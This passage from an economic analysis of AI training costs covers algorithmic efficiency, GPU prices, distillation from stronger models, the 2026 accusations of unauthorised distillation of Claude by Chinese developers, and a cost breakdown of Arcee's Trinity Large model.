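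A further experiment compared LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to the 1.3 × 10²² FLOP of a typical notable model in 2023, the total gain from all improvements is 3,360-fold. The switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

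The extrapolation goes far beyond the scale of these experiments, in which the largest Transformer had 29 million parameters and the runs used thousands of times less compute than the models of 2023. Epoch AI adds that capabilities rose in the past year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by larger scale.

If the finding holds, small developers have gained much less from new methods than the headline rates imply. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of perhaps 20-fold over the whole period, less than the roughly 32-fold that hardware would gain in a decade under Moore's law. But a developer working at that scale is far from the frontier. DeepSeek used about 250 times as much compute for DeepSeek-V3 as the 2023 level in the study, so second-tier developers already get most of the Transformer's advantage, and those who miss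 out are mainly universities and small firms.

A new method that works best at large scale could still widen the gap between second-tier developers and the leaders. Suppose a method halves the compute needed for a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cuts it to a quarter for a run of 5 × 10²⁶. A developer at the near-frontier threshold then gets twice as much from its compute and the leader gets four times as much, so the effective gap between them grows from tenfold to twentyfold. The smaller developer may also overlook the method's value, because the gains look small in small-scale tests.

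In such cases, cheaper compute and better methods reinforce each other. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case, in which better algorithms improve a model only if the developer has enough training compute to use them. A published method would then not help a small developer until compute became cheap enough for a larger run.

Past gains from these methods are also a poor guide to future ones. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers becomes 63% more efficient each year when measured against LSTMs, but has a constant twofold advantage when measured against ordinary Transformers. Newcomers already start with Transformers, so they cannot gain efficiency by switching from LSTMs.

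### What a price fall is worth in months of progress

The cost of a training run that reaches a fixed capability depends on both rents and efficiency:

cost = starting cost × (new price ÷ old price) ÷ efficiency gain

The gain has to be the one that applies at the scale of the run. To find how many months of algorithmic progress save as much as a given price fall, calculate:

months = 12 × log(old price ÷ new price) ÷ log(annual efficiency gain)

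If the compute needed for a given capability falls 3× a year, halving the price of compute cuts the training cost by the same amount as about seven and a half months of algorithmic progress. The last column of the table applies the cost formula to a capability that cost $42 million to reach in October 2025, when an H100 cost $1.70 an hour. It assumes an H100 price of $2.75 an hour in December 2026, which is a rough estimate.

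| Efficiency gain per year | Price falls by half | Price falls to a quarter | Cost of the same capability in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57× | 18 months | 37 months | $40 million |
| 3× | 7.6 months | 15 months | $19 million |
| 6× | 4.6 months | 9.3 months | $8 million |
| 10× | 3.6 months | 7.2 months | $5 million |
| 16× | 3.0 months | 6.0 months | $3 million |

If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, the cost of the run fell by more than half in 14 months, even though rents rose by about 60%. Higher rents offset nearly all the savings from better methods only at the lowest rate of efficiency improvement.

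Algorithmic efficiency also mattered more than the fall in GPU rents. The 44% drop in H100 contract prices between early 2023 and October 2025 equals about six months of algorithmic progress at 3× a year. Over the same two and a half years, progress at that rate would have cut the compute needed for a fixed capability about 16-fold. Better chips also have a smaller effect than algorithmic progress. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, computing performance per dollar spent on AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023.

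As with a fall in compute prices, the percentage saving on the whole programme is smaller than the saving on compute. If compute makes up 60% of the programme's cost, and the compute used for experiments shrinks in proportion to the final run, a threefold efficiency gain cuts the total cost by 40%.

Moonshot claims that its Kimi K3 model has 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of its predecessor, K2. Nobody has independently confirmed that figure. If it is right, Moonshot needs 60% less compute for the same result, which saves as much as a fall in the H100 price from $2.35 to $0.94 an hour.

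Savings from published methods also remain available when compute prices rise, whereas a price fall helps only those who rent or buy before it reverses, as it did in early 2026. DeepSeek, for example, cannot withdraw the techniques it described in its report on DeepSeek-V3.

A secret method lowers training costs only for the developer that has it. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft, the most efficient developer in their data, gets about 60 times as much from its compute as small developers do, while DeepSeek gets 2.3 times as much. Microsoft's figure may partly reflect training on text from stronger models. Among large developers, the compute needed for a modest MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold in little more than two years. Company-specific techniques and shared progress contributed about equally to this fall. A newcomer can count only on the shared progress, which was about 3.5×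 a year in these data.

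## Learning from the leaders' models and methods

Shared progress, like a lower chip price, helps the leaders too. To narrow the gap, a developer with a tenth of a leader's compute needs something that benefits it more than the leader. Epoch AI applies this test to three ways of keeping up: inventing better methods faster than the leaders, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the outputs of their models.

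Epoch AI asks whether such a developer can compete at the frontier. Training a near-frontier model is easier, because it only has to match the best model of a year ago. The compute used in leading training runs grows about fivefold a year, so a developer with a tenth of the leader's current compute has half of what the leader used a year earlier, and only has to make up that factor of two.

### Inventing better methods

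A shortage of chips gives a developer a strong reason to invent more efficient methods. DeepSeek devised multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs to keep track of earlier text. It also devised group relative policy optimisation, a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute because it compares several attempts at the same task instead of training a second model to judge them. A small developer can also risk trying untested ideas more easily, because a failed run wastes less money.

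Inventing new methods takes experiments, and the leaders can afford far more of them. They also pay higher salaries, which helps them attract researchers. The Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models (which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer) all came from Google and OpenAI. Epoch AI concludes that developers with little compute have no advantage in inventing methods, and that the leaders may have one.

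That track record is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of these inventions may not have needed much compute. But an invention helps other developers catch up only while the leaders don't have it, and DeepSeek published both of its methods, so the leaders can use them too.

### Copying the leaders' methods

Developers can often reproduce a breakthrough quickly once they know it is possible. AlphaFold 2 is Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. In 2021 a small academic team came close to matching it within seven months, knowing little more than its general design. Epoch AI estimated from a published chart that the team's program scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. The team's program used roughly half the compute.

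After OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, several other laboratories released their own within months. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the others were further behind than the release dates suggest. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a tenth of its estimate for o1, but the o1 figure is a guess.

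Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold difference in compute. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, while the leader kept advancing. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend most of their research compute on experiments. Leaders also copy from followers, especially from open-weight models, and researchers move between the two groups.

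A follower's ability to reach the near-frontier depends more on how soon it can copy the leaders' methods than on whether the leaders copy too. If methods improve threefold a year, the compute needed for a given capability halves every seven and a half months. A follower whose methods are at most about four months behind the leader's could then match the leader's year-old model with a tenth of the leader's current compute. If methods improve sixfold a year, the follower could do this with methods seven months behind. The AlphaFold and o1 examples suggest that copying takes roughly this long, though a method that the leaders keep secret could take much longer.

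### Training on a stronger model's outputs

In distillation, a model called the student trains on the answers of a stronger model, called the teacher. In the original form of the technique, the student also learns from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token. A closed model usually provides only the finished text, which contains less information.

DeepSeek distilled R1 into several sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The table gives the results that Epoch AI reports. AIME and MATH test competition mathematics, and GPQA tests graduate-level science.

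| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student model kept 87% to 97% of its teacher's score on each test. The smallest kept 86% on MATH but only 36% on AIME, so a small model can learn the easier skills without learning the harder ones. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad set of capabilities.

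Distilling R1 took about 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training used 3,700 times as many. By the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, training the 32-billion-parameter student once on this text takes 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is about 860 GPU-hours at 25% utilisation, or less than $2,000 at $2 an hour. This excludes the cost of producing the examples and the cost of the student's pre-training, which Alibaba had already paid for.

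Epoch AI finds that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed to reach a given benchmark score several-fold on GPQA and a hundredfold or more on MATH. This large difference suggests that the savings depend heavily on which skill the developer wants.

There is less evidence on broad capability. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one of the techniques used, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper bound on distillation's contribution. OpenAI distils its "mini" models from its larger ones, and they probably have several times fewer parameters. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but the mini models do considerably worse on some benchmarks, particularly those that require a lot of factual knowledge. The two examples are hard to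 compare because the first saving is in training tokens and the second is in parameters.

Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it. Unlike the other two routes, distillation clearly favours the follower, because a leader has no stronger model to learn from. If it reduces the follower's compute needs threefold, a tenfold gap shrinks to 3.3-fold, or about nine months of growth in training compute. That saving would cut the follower's compute bill as much as a fall in the H100 price from $2.35 to $0.78 an hour.

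### The accusations of 2026

Many developers legitimately distil their own models, but some are accused of training on a competitor's model without permission. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in breach of Anthropic's terms of service and its ban on use in China. The last column of the table uses a rough figure of 10,000 tokens per exchange, which Epoch AI takes from the AI researcher Nathan Lambert.

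| Developer | Exchanges | Main capabilities targeted, according to Anthropic | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | software agents, coding, computer use, vision | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding agents, use of software tools | 130 billion |

Lambert thinks data on MiniMax's scale could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. DeepSeek's total is less than half of the 4 billion tokens used to distil R1, so this campaign can explain only a small part of DeepSeek's progress unless the examples were unusually valuable. OpenAI had separately accused DeepSeek of distilling its models in a memo to a US House committee earlier that month.

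Anthropic says it attributed each campaign with high confidence, using technical records and in some cases confirmation from other companies. It reports that when it released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic also has an interest in these claims, since it competes with the three companies and argues that their distillation strengthens the case for US limits on chip exports, which it has long supported.

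CNN asked all three companies for comment, but *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reports no reply from any of them. In June Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba. Alibaba had not responded to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times when the paper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told the paper that Anthropic was trying to hold back Chinese competitors.

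The accusations grew over the summer. On 8 September, three US security agencies named six Chinese companies, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*. Anthropic's figures from that month included more than 151 million exchanges linked to Alibaba between May and July, and more than 12.1 million linked to DeepSeek in two weeks of July. China's Ministry of Commerce called the US claims groundless on 9 September. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and accused Washington of a double standard. In that reply, the ministry defended the practice in general but didn't address what any particular company did.

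The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much a model improved. Some exchanges may not have produced training data at all. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports Anthropic's allegation that Moonshot passed some customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as those of its own model, Kimi. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) describes how, when US officials accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distillation, researchers objected that there was no evidence and pointed to the model's technical innovations.

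Evidence from the models themselves is weak. Denain and Wu mention tests in which Z.ai's GLM-5 often identified itself as Claude, but it could have learned to do so from AI-written text on the web. Analysts have also compared the words that different models overuse. Some conclude that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI outputs to training on Google Gemini outputs. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight such comparisons deserve.

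### What limits distillation

Leaders can keep their best models to themselves or offer them only to selected customers. The Next Web reports that the campaigns Anthropic identified all targeted its generally available models, not its more restricted Mythos. But a short delay does little to stop a near-frontier developer. If the leader withholds a model for six months, the best public model may still be as good as the year-old model the follower has to match.

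Leaders can also make their public models harder to learn from. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that new safeguards reduced the data that distillers collected by about 90% to 99%. This is the company's own early measurement, and it covers only Claude. If the same cut applied to MiniMax's 130 billion tokens, 1.3 to 13 billion would remain. The upper end is more than DeepSeek used to distil R1, so a developer that collects as much data as MiniMax could lose most of it and still have enough to improve its model.

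Benchmarks may also overstate how well distilled models work in practice. If a developer sends the teacher model tasks that resemble popular tests, the student's scores can rise faster than its general ability. A follower that matches the leaders on a few tests may therefore still fall short of near-frontier capability.

Distillation also can't fully replace reinforcement learning. Lambert argues that a model needs large amounts of its own trial and error to reason well across many kinds of task. The follower therefore has to pay for its model to make these attempts, although a stronger model can reduce part of the cost of reinforcement learning. Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning, and that distillers can also use a leading model to write the tasks.

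### Starting from another developer's open weights

DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models cost little to train because Alibaba had already pre-trained them. Any developer can likewise start from an open-weight base model, and can add knowledge as well as reasoning skills by continuing the pre-training on new text. For example, training DeepSeek-V4-Pro on another trillion tokens would take about 3% of its original pre-training compute, or roughly $0.8 million at $2.35 per GPU-hour. The developer would still need a cluster with fast interconnects and enough memory to hold the model, but for days instead of months.

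Whether developers that build on other companies' weights count as able to train a near-frontier model depends on the purpose of the count. They should be included in a count of organisations that can offer a strong model or remove its safeguards, but not in a count of those that could produce such a model independently, because adapting a base model does not show that a developer has the skills for pre-training at scale.

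A developer that builds on open-weight models also depends on its supplier to keep releasing them. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba has kept its best models closed since mid-2024 while releasing most of the others. By contrast, Baidu, another Chinese company, released the weights of its ERNIE 4.5 model after DeepSeek-R1 appeared. If the suppliers of the strongest open-weight models stopped releasing new ones, developers that rely on them could keep using the old ones but would fall further behind the frontier each month.

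The boundary between training a model and adapting someone else's is becoming less clear as post-training grows. A company that spends $50 million on reinforcement learning with someone else's base model has done more of the work than one that spends $2,000 on fine-tuning. A practical test is whether the developer could train a comparable base model itself. By that test, most developers that only fine-tune open-weight models are not near-frontier developers, however well their models perform. Cheaper chips also do little to increase the number of developers that only fine-tune, because halving the price of a $2,000 run saves only $1,000.

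## Budgets and results of second-tier and open-weight developers

A developer that pre-trains its own model pays far more than $2,000, but it can still spend a small fraction of what the leading laboratories do. Many second-tier developers publish enough about their models for outsiders to estimate the compute used, but very few disclose what they spent.

### Compute, cost and scores

The FLOP figures in the table cover only pre-training and use the usual estimate of six FLOP per active parameter per token. A dash marks a missing figure. The table includes DeepSeek-V3 as a reference point from 2024.

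| Model | Active parameters (total) | Training tokens | Pre-training FLOP | Chip-hours and stated cost | Independent result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 37 billion (671 billion) | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 million H800-hours; $5.6 million for the final run | – |
| Arcee Trinity Large (January 2026) | 13 billion (400 billion) | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 million B300-hours; $20 million for four models | Intelligence Index: 31.9 (reasoning version) |
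| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 13 billion (284 billion) | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 49 billion (1.6 trillion) | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | – | Intelligence Index: 53 (August update) |
| Z.ai GLM-5.2 (2026) | 40–55 billion (753 billion) | – | – | – | Intelligence Index: 53 |
| Moonshot Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 104 billion (2.8 trillion) | – | – | – | AA-Briefcase: second to Claude Fable 5 |
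| Xiaomi MiMo-V2.6-Pro (2026) | – (about 1 trillion) | – | – | – | JFinBench: below DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
| Mistral Large 4 (2026) | – (about 1 trillion) | – | – | – | Intelligence Index v5.0: 26.0 |

The testing company Artificial Analysis calculates the Intelligence Index by averaging several benchmarks. It sometimes changes the benchmarks, so scores from different versions aren't comparable. When version 4.0 came out, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, scored 51, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. The scores for DeepSeek and Z.ai are from August 2026, as reported by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). Mistral's score comes from Sebastian Raschka's gallery of models and uses version 5.0, so it can't be compared with the other two.

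*JFinBench* (2026) tested several of these models on the same questions from recent Japanese financial certification exams. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored higher than MiMo-V2.6-Pro and Mistral Large 4, though it has about half as many parameters. Across nine open-weight models, those with more total parameters generally scored higher (a correlation of 0.82). The exams cover only one subject in one country, but new ones appear regularly, so developers are less likely to have trained on the answers.

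Moonshot's Kimi K3 probably took the most compute of any model in the table. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) describes it as a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through 16 of its 896 experts. If Moonshot used as much training data as DeepSeek did for V4-Pro, pre-training took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That would take 23 million H100-hours at 25% utilisation and cost $54 million at $2.35 an hour. To reach the near-frontier threshold of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in pre-training, Moonshot would have needed about 80 trillion tokens.

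Even the largest of these models probably falls short of the compute threshold, although some come close to the leading models on benchmarks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training took less than half as much compute as GPT-4, which OpenAI released more than three years earlier.

### How Arcee trained Trinity Large

Arcee, a start-up in San Francisco, has given the fullest public account of what a newcomer's programme cost. It has about 30 employees and had raised just under $50 million, according to VentureBeat. Until 2025 it mostly fine-tuned other developers' models for customers, and 64 H100s were enough for that work. In July 2025 it released the first model it had built itself, with 4.5 billion parameters, and immediately began planning one almost a hundred times larger.

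Lucas Atkins, Arcee's chief technology officer, described the project in an interview with Interconnects, Nathan Lambert's newsletter. The team spent about two months choosing a design, mostly by looking for published methods that another laboratory had used successfully. It adopted Muon, an algorithm for adjusting a model's parameters, partly because Moonshot had trained a large model with it. Arcee then trained two smaller models, Trinity Nano and Trinity Mini, on 10 trillion tokens each. Mini was mainly a rehearsal for the large model.

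For Trinity Large, Arcee used a cluster of 2,048 B300s managed by the start-up Prime Intellect. The first attempts failed. After about a trillion tokens, the routing step began to send too many tokens to some experts and too few to others, and the model stopped improving. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes several fixes that each helped only for a while. With little time left, the engineers made six changes at once, including a return from 8-bit to 16-bit arithmetic and a new method for balancing the experts, which they had tested only briefly at very small scale.

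The next run was stable, and pre-training took 33 days. The team had made all six changes at once, so it never found out which had solved the problem. A better-funded developer would have tested them separately. Arcee wrote in its announcement, "We don't have infinite retries." It had committed nearly half of all the money it had ever raised.

### What the $20 million covered

Arcee said it spent $20 million on four models over six months, including compute, salaries, data, storage and operations. VentureBeat and The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital* both attribute the entire sum to the 33-day run. That can't be right, because the run took about 1.62 million chip-hours (2,048 chips × 33 days × 24 hours), and each would have cost more than $12, far above rental prices at the time.

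B300 rents rose 58% in the year to November 2026, which implies that a B300 cost very roughly $4.50 to $7 an hour in late 2025. At those prices, pre-training Trinity Large cost $7 million to $11 million. The two smaller models took up to 0.9 million H200-hours, or about $2 million at $2 an hour. Compute for the three pre-training runs therefore made up roughly half to two-thirds of the total, close to the 60% assumed earlier for a typical programme. If Arcee had waited a year, pre-training Trinity Large would have cost $4 million to $7 million more.

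The rest of the money had to cover the failed attempts, post-training, staff and data. Thirteen people at Arcee worked on the model every day. At $350,000 a year each, six months of their time would have cost $2.3 million. But the technical report also lists seven authors from Prime Intellect and credits 30 people at DatologyAI, the start-up that prepared the training data and generated more than 8 trillion tokens of it with other models. Atkins calls DatologyAI almost an extension of Arcee's research team and notes that a successful model also benefits DatologyAI. So Arcee may have paid less than another newcomer would.

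Arcee's programme cost only about two to three times as much as its largest pre-training run. At OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, R&D compute alone cost 4 to 10 times as much as the final runs. Arcee's experience is some evidence that a follower can skip most of the experiments by relying on published methods. However, Arcee ran a high risk of failure, and its finished model was not as good as those of the companies that had done the experiments.

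### How well Arcee used its chips

Arcee has not published its utilisation, as Lockwood points out in his notes on the model, but the other figures allow an estimate. Trinity Large took 6 × 13 billion × 17 trillion ≈ 1.33 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The speed of each chip was therefore:

1.33 × 10²⁴ FLOP ÷ (1.62 million hours × 3,600) ≈ 227 trillion FLOP per second

The B300's 16-bit peak is about 2,250 trillion operations per second, so utilisation was only 10%. DeepSeek got 343 trillion out of the much slower H800. The same calculation for the smaller models, using the training times Atkins gave in the interview, produces similarly low figures.

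| Model | Active parameters | Pre-training FLOP | Chips and time | Speed per chip (FLOP per second) | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity Nano | 1 billion | 6.0 × 10²² | 512 H200s, 30 days | 45 trillion | 5% |
| Trinity Mini | 3 billion | 1.8 × 10²³ | 512 H200s, 45 days | 90 trillion | 9% |
| Trinity Large | 13 billion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 2,048 B300s, 33 days | 227 trillion | 10% |

The figures for Nano and Mini are probably too low, because both runs started on smaller clusters. Trinity Large's figure might also be too low. Atkins says the first ten days of training went badly, and if the 33 days include them, utilisation in the successful run was nearly 15%. That would still be at the bottom of the 15% to 35% range that Denain and Wu assume for pre-training.

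Part of the explanation is that Trinity Large's layers are less than half as wide as DeepSeek-V3's and very few of its experts are active at a time, so each chip works on many small calculations that don't keep it busy. The B300 chip had also only just come out, the cluster suffered intermittent faults, and some of the standard software did not fully support the chip. *Trinity Large & torchtitan* (Sirovatka, 2026), a set of slides by a Prime Intellect engineer, reports that one software upgrade slowed training by 10%. A later upgrade made it about 5% faster.

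At 35% utilisation, the run would have taken about ten days instead of 33, cutting its compute bill by 71%. Of the falls in chip prices discussed so far, only a drop to the operating cost of old chips would save more. The calculation leaves out some advantages of a sparse design, such as Trinity Large's low running costs. Still, inexperience can add more to the cost of a team's first large training run than high chip rents do.

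### What the $20 million bought

Arcee could afford only light post-training for the first release, a January 2026 preview that scored 24% on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition. A reasoning version, Trinity-Large-Thinking, followed in the spring and scored 96%. Arcee gave the $20 million figure in January, when it was still planning another month of reinforcement learning, so the reasoning version probably cost more.

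In Arcee's own tests, Trinity-Large-Thinking scored close to the best models on some tasks and well behind on others. On PinchBench, a test of software agents, it scored 91.9, compared with 93.3 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), it scored 76.3%, compared with 89.2% for Opus 4.6. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, it scored 63.2%, compared with 75.6% for Opus 4.6.

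An independent ranking is less favourable. MEO Advisors, which republishes scores from Artificial Analysis, lists Trinity-Large-Thinking at 31.9, below OpenAI's smaller open-weight model gpt-oss-120b (33.3) and Qwen3.5-9B (32.4), an Alibaba model with only 9 billion parameters. It also scores below OpenAI's o3 (38.4) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (34.6), which both came out about a year earlier, so by this measure Arcee's model is not near-frontier. The list is second-hand and covers only one index, but Arcee's GPQA score supports the same conclusion, as it is less than five percentage points above the 71.5% that DeepSeek-R1 had reached more than a year earlier.

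Arcee had not expected to match the leaders. It set its target in July 2025, when the best open models included GLM-4.5, and Atkins says a team can't design a model to compete with whatever will exist six months later. According to the technical report, Trinity's base model is competitive with GLM-4.5's while using about 40% as many active parameters. Arcee thus reached its target about six months after setting it, but Z.ai had released GLM-4.6 and GLM-4.7 by then.

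Trinity Large also attracted users because of its low price. Its developer charged $0.90 per million output tokens, compared with $25 for Opus 4.6, and the preview became the most-used American open model on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models. A model can attract users without being near the frontier, which is one reason a company might accept the risk of training one.

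### What the leaders spend

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending the equivalent of Arcee's $20 million on compute and infrastructure about every four and a half hours. Grok 4's training run, the largest known, used nearly 400 times as much compute as Trinity Large's.

Spending by the companies between these extremes is closer to Arcee's than to Anthropic's. In a year, MiniMax's spending on R&D compute was about 7 times Arcee's whole budget, and Z.ai's was about 11 times. Each amount was at most 3% of Anthropic's 2025 compute and infrastructure bill, although that bill also includes the cost of serving customers.

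Z.ai's higher spending seems to have given it considerably more capable models than Arcee's. In August, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was level with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, while Arcee's Trinity-Large-Thinking ranked below year-old models. The spending figure for Z.ai stops in June 2025 and its later spending was probably higher, so this capability probably cost more than the comparison suggests. Z.ai had also been training large models for years.

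Spending more does not guarantee a better model. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on the Intelligence Index in August, one point below both GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Even if Alibaba used as many tokens as DeepSeek and all 27 billion parameters are active, pre-training Qwen took only about half as much compute as pre-training V4-Pro. The index may not measure everything the larger models can do, and Alibaba may have trained this model on the outputs of a larger Qwen model, whose cost would then belong in the comparison. Post-training can also improve results. *JFinBench* found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a version of Kimi K3 with further post-training, scored 3.5 points higher than the original at the same size.

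### How far open-weight models lag

Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones, well within the one-year limit for a near-frontier model. DeepSeek's similar estimate for V4-Pro covers only reasoning. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the model also trails Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on knowledge tests, and that in DeepSeek's internal agent tests it approaches Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had already replaced.

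Kimi K3 came closer to the leading models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) compares it with those available at its release in July. It ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 on GDPval-AA v2, and only Claude Fable 5 beat it on AA-Briefcase, which tests AI agents on office work. Moonshot priced it accordingly, at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, so unlike DeepSeek-R1 it was not a cheap substitute for the leading models.

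These lags are for the best open-weight model at a given time, which usually comes from one of a few Chinese companies. A four-month lag therefore doesn't mean that every company with a second-tier budget can get that close to the leaders. Arcee's model, which was also open-weight, was about a year behind.

Benchmarks can also make trailing developers look closer to the frontier than they are, partly because developers choose which results to publish. Trinity-Large-Thinking would be a few months behind Anthropic if judged by PinchBench alone, but more than a year behind if judged by GPQA.

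How strong a model looks also depends on which rivals it is compared with. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a fully open model with 375 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. Compared with four other open-weight models, the model ranks first on two benchmarks and second on eight. On one test of tool use, it beats OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and comes close to GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. But Terra, unlike the other two, was not running at its highest effort setting, and OpenAI had released the stronger GPT-6 Astra by November 2026. *K2-Horizon* also reports that the model has room to improve at web browsing and open-ended tasks.

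As with o1, release dates understate the leaders' advantage. If leaders hold back their best models for longer, followers appear to catch up even when the true gap stays the same.

### How the minimum has moved since 2024

DeepSeek's models show that a dollar of compute could buy more in 2026, because reaching the level of late 2024 took less compute than before. V4-Flash used about a quarter less pre-training compute than DeepSeek-V3. In DeepSeek's internal tests, the V4-Flash base model still beat the base model of V3.2, a later version of V3, on most benchmarks.

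Staying near the frontier became more expensive. DeepSeek's V4-Pro came about 18 months after V3 and took three times as much pre-training compute. If DeepSeek's chips ran at the same speed as they had for V3, V4-Pro took 7.9 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2.35 per chip-hour, that is $18 million, compared with $5.3 million for V3's pre-training at $2. DeepSeek owns many of its chips, so these are not its actual expenses, but a newcomer renting a cluster would have faced a similar increase.

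Compute for DeepSeek's flagship model therefore grew about twofold a year, while the largest runs grew about fivefold. Better methods, and possibly distillation, kept DeepSeek close to the leaders even as the compute gap widened. If those gains slow, the minimum budget for a near-frontier model will have to grow faster.

Individuals can now afford to train a small language model from scratch. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a 2-billion-parameter model meant to rival Alibaba's 2024 model Qwen2-1.5B. Training took 22,500 GPU-hours and, according to the paper's title, less than $5,090 on RTX 5090s, which are graphics cards for home computers. That is at most $0.23 per GPU-hour. Lambert mentions in the Interconnects interview that a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model takes the Allen Institute about 11 days on 128 H100s, or roughly $68,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. Neither model is near the frontier, but projects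 like these give engineers experience, and a more ambitious developer could hire them.

### Does near-frontier training cost only a few million dollars?

V4-Flash best supports this claim. If utilisation was 15% to 35%, pre-training took 2.0 to 4.7 million chip-hours, which would have cost $5 million to $11 million at $2.35 an hour. DeepSeek says that with more thinking time, the model's reasoning is comparable to that of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which were then less than a year old. The claim is therefore roughly true if "near-frontier" refers only to reasoning and "training" only to the final pre-training run.

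It is wrong under a broader definition of either term. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that V4-Flash knows less than V4-Pro and does worse on the hardest agent tasks, so its general capability is further from the frontier than its reasoning. The pre-training figure excludes post-training, and V4-Flash also benefited from research and data that the company prepared for the whole V4 series.

Pre-training both V4 models would have cost about $32 million at 25% utilisation and the same rental price. At the three companies with published estimates, total R&D compute was 4 to 10 times the compute used for final training runs. If the same was true of DeepSeek, compute for the V4 series cost $130 million to $320 million. This excludes staff and data costs, and DeepSeek has not confirmed any such figure.

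Arcee's complete programme cost much less, about $20 million, and produced a useful model that was roughly a year or slightly more behind the frontier. The smallest budget that would have bought a near-frontier model in 2026 probably lies between that sum and the few hundred million dollars that Z.ai and MiniMax spent. A more experienced team with Arcee's budget might have trained a near-frontier model, since tripling utilisation would have tripled the compute it could afford for the main run.

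## Government-subsidised chips and national model builders

Some developers don't have to raise the money for a large training run because a government provides the chips. Governments sell chip-hours below the market price, grant free time on a public supercomputer, or lend chips to teams in a contest, all of which lower the price of compute for chosen developers.

When market rents fall, the leader can buy more compute too, so a follower still needs a tenth of the leader's budget to do a tenth of its training. A subsidy changes that. If only the follower gets a discount *d* on the market price *p*, its budget *B* buys *B*/((1 − *d*)*p*) hours. To reach a tenth of the hours of a leader with budget *L*, it needs:

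*B* ≥ (1 − *d*) × *L*/10

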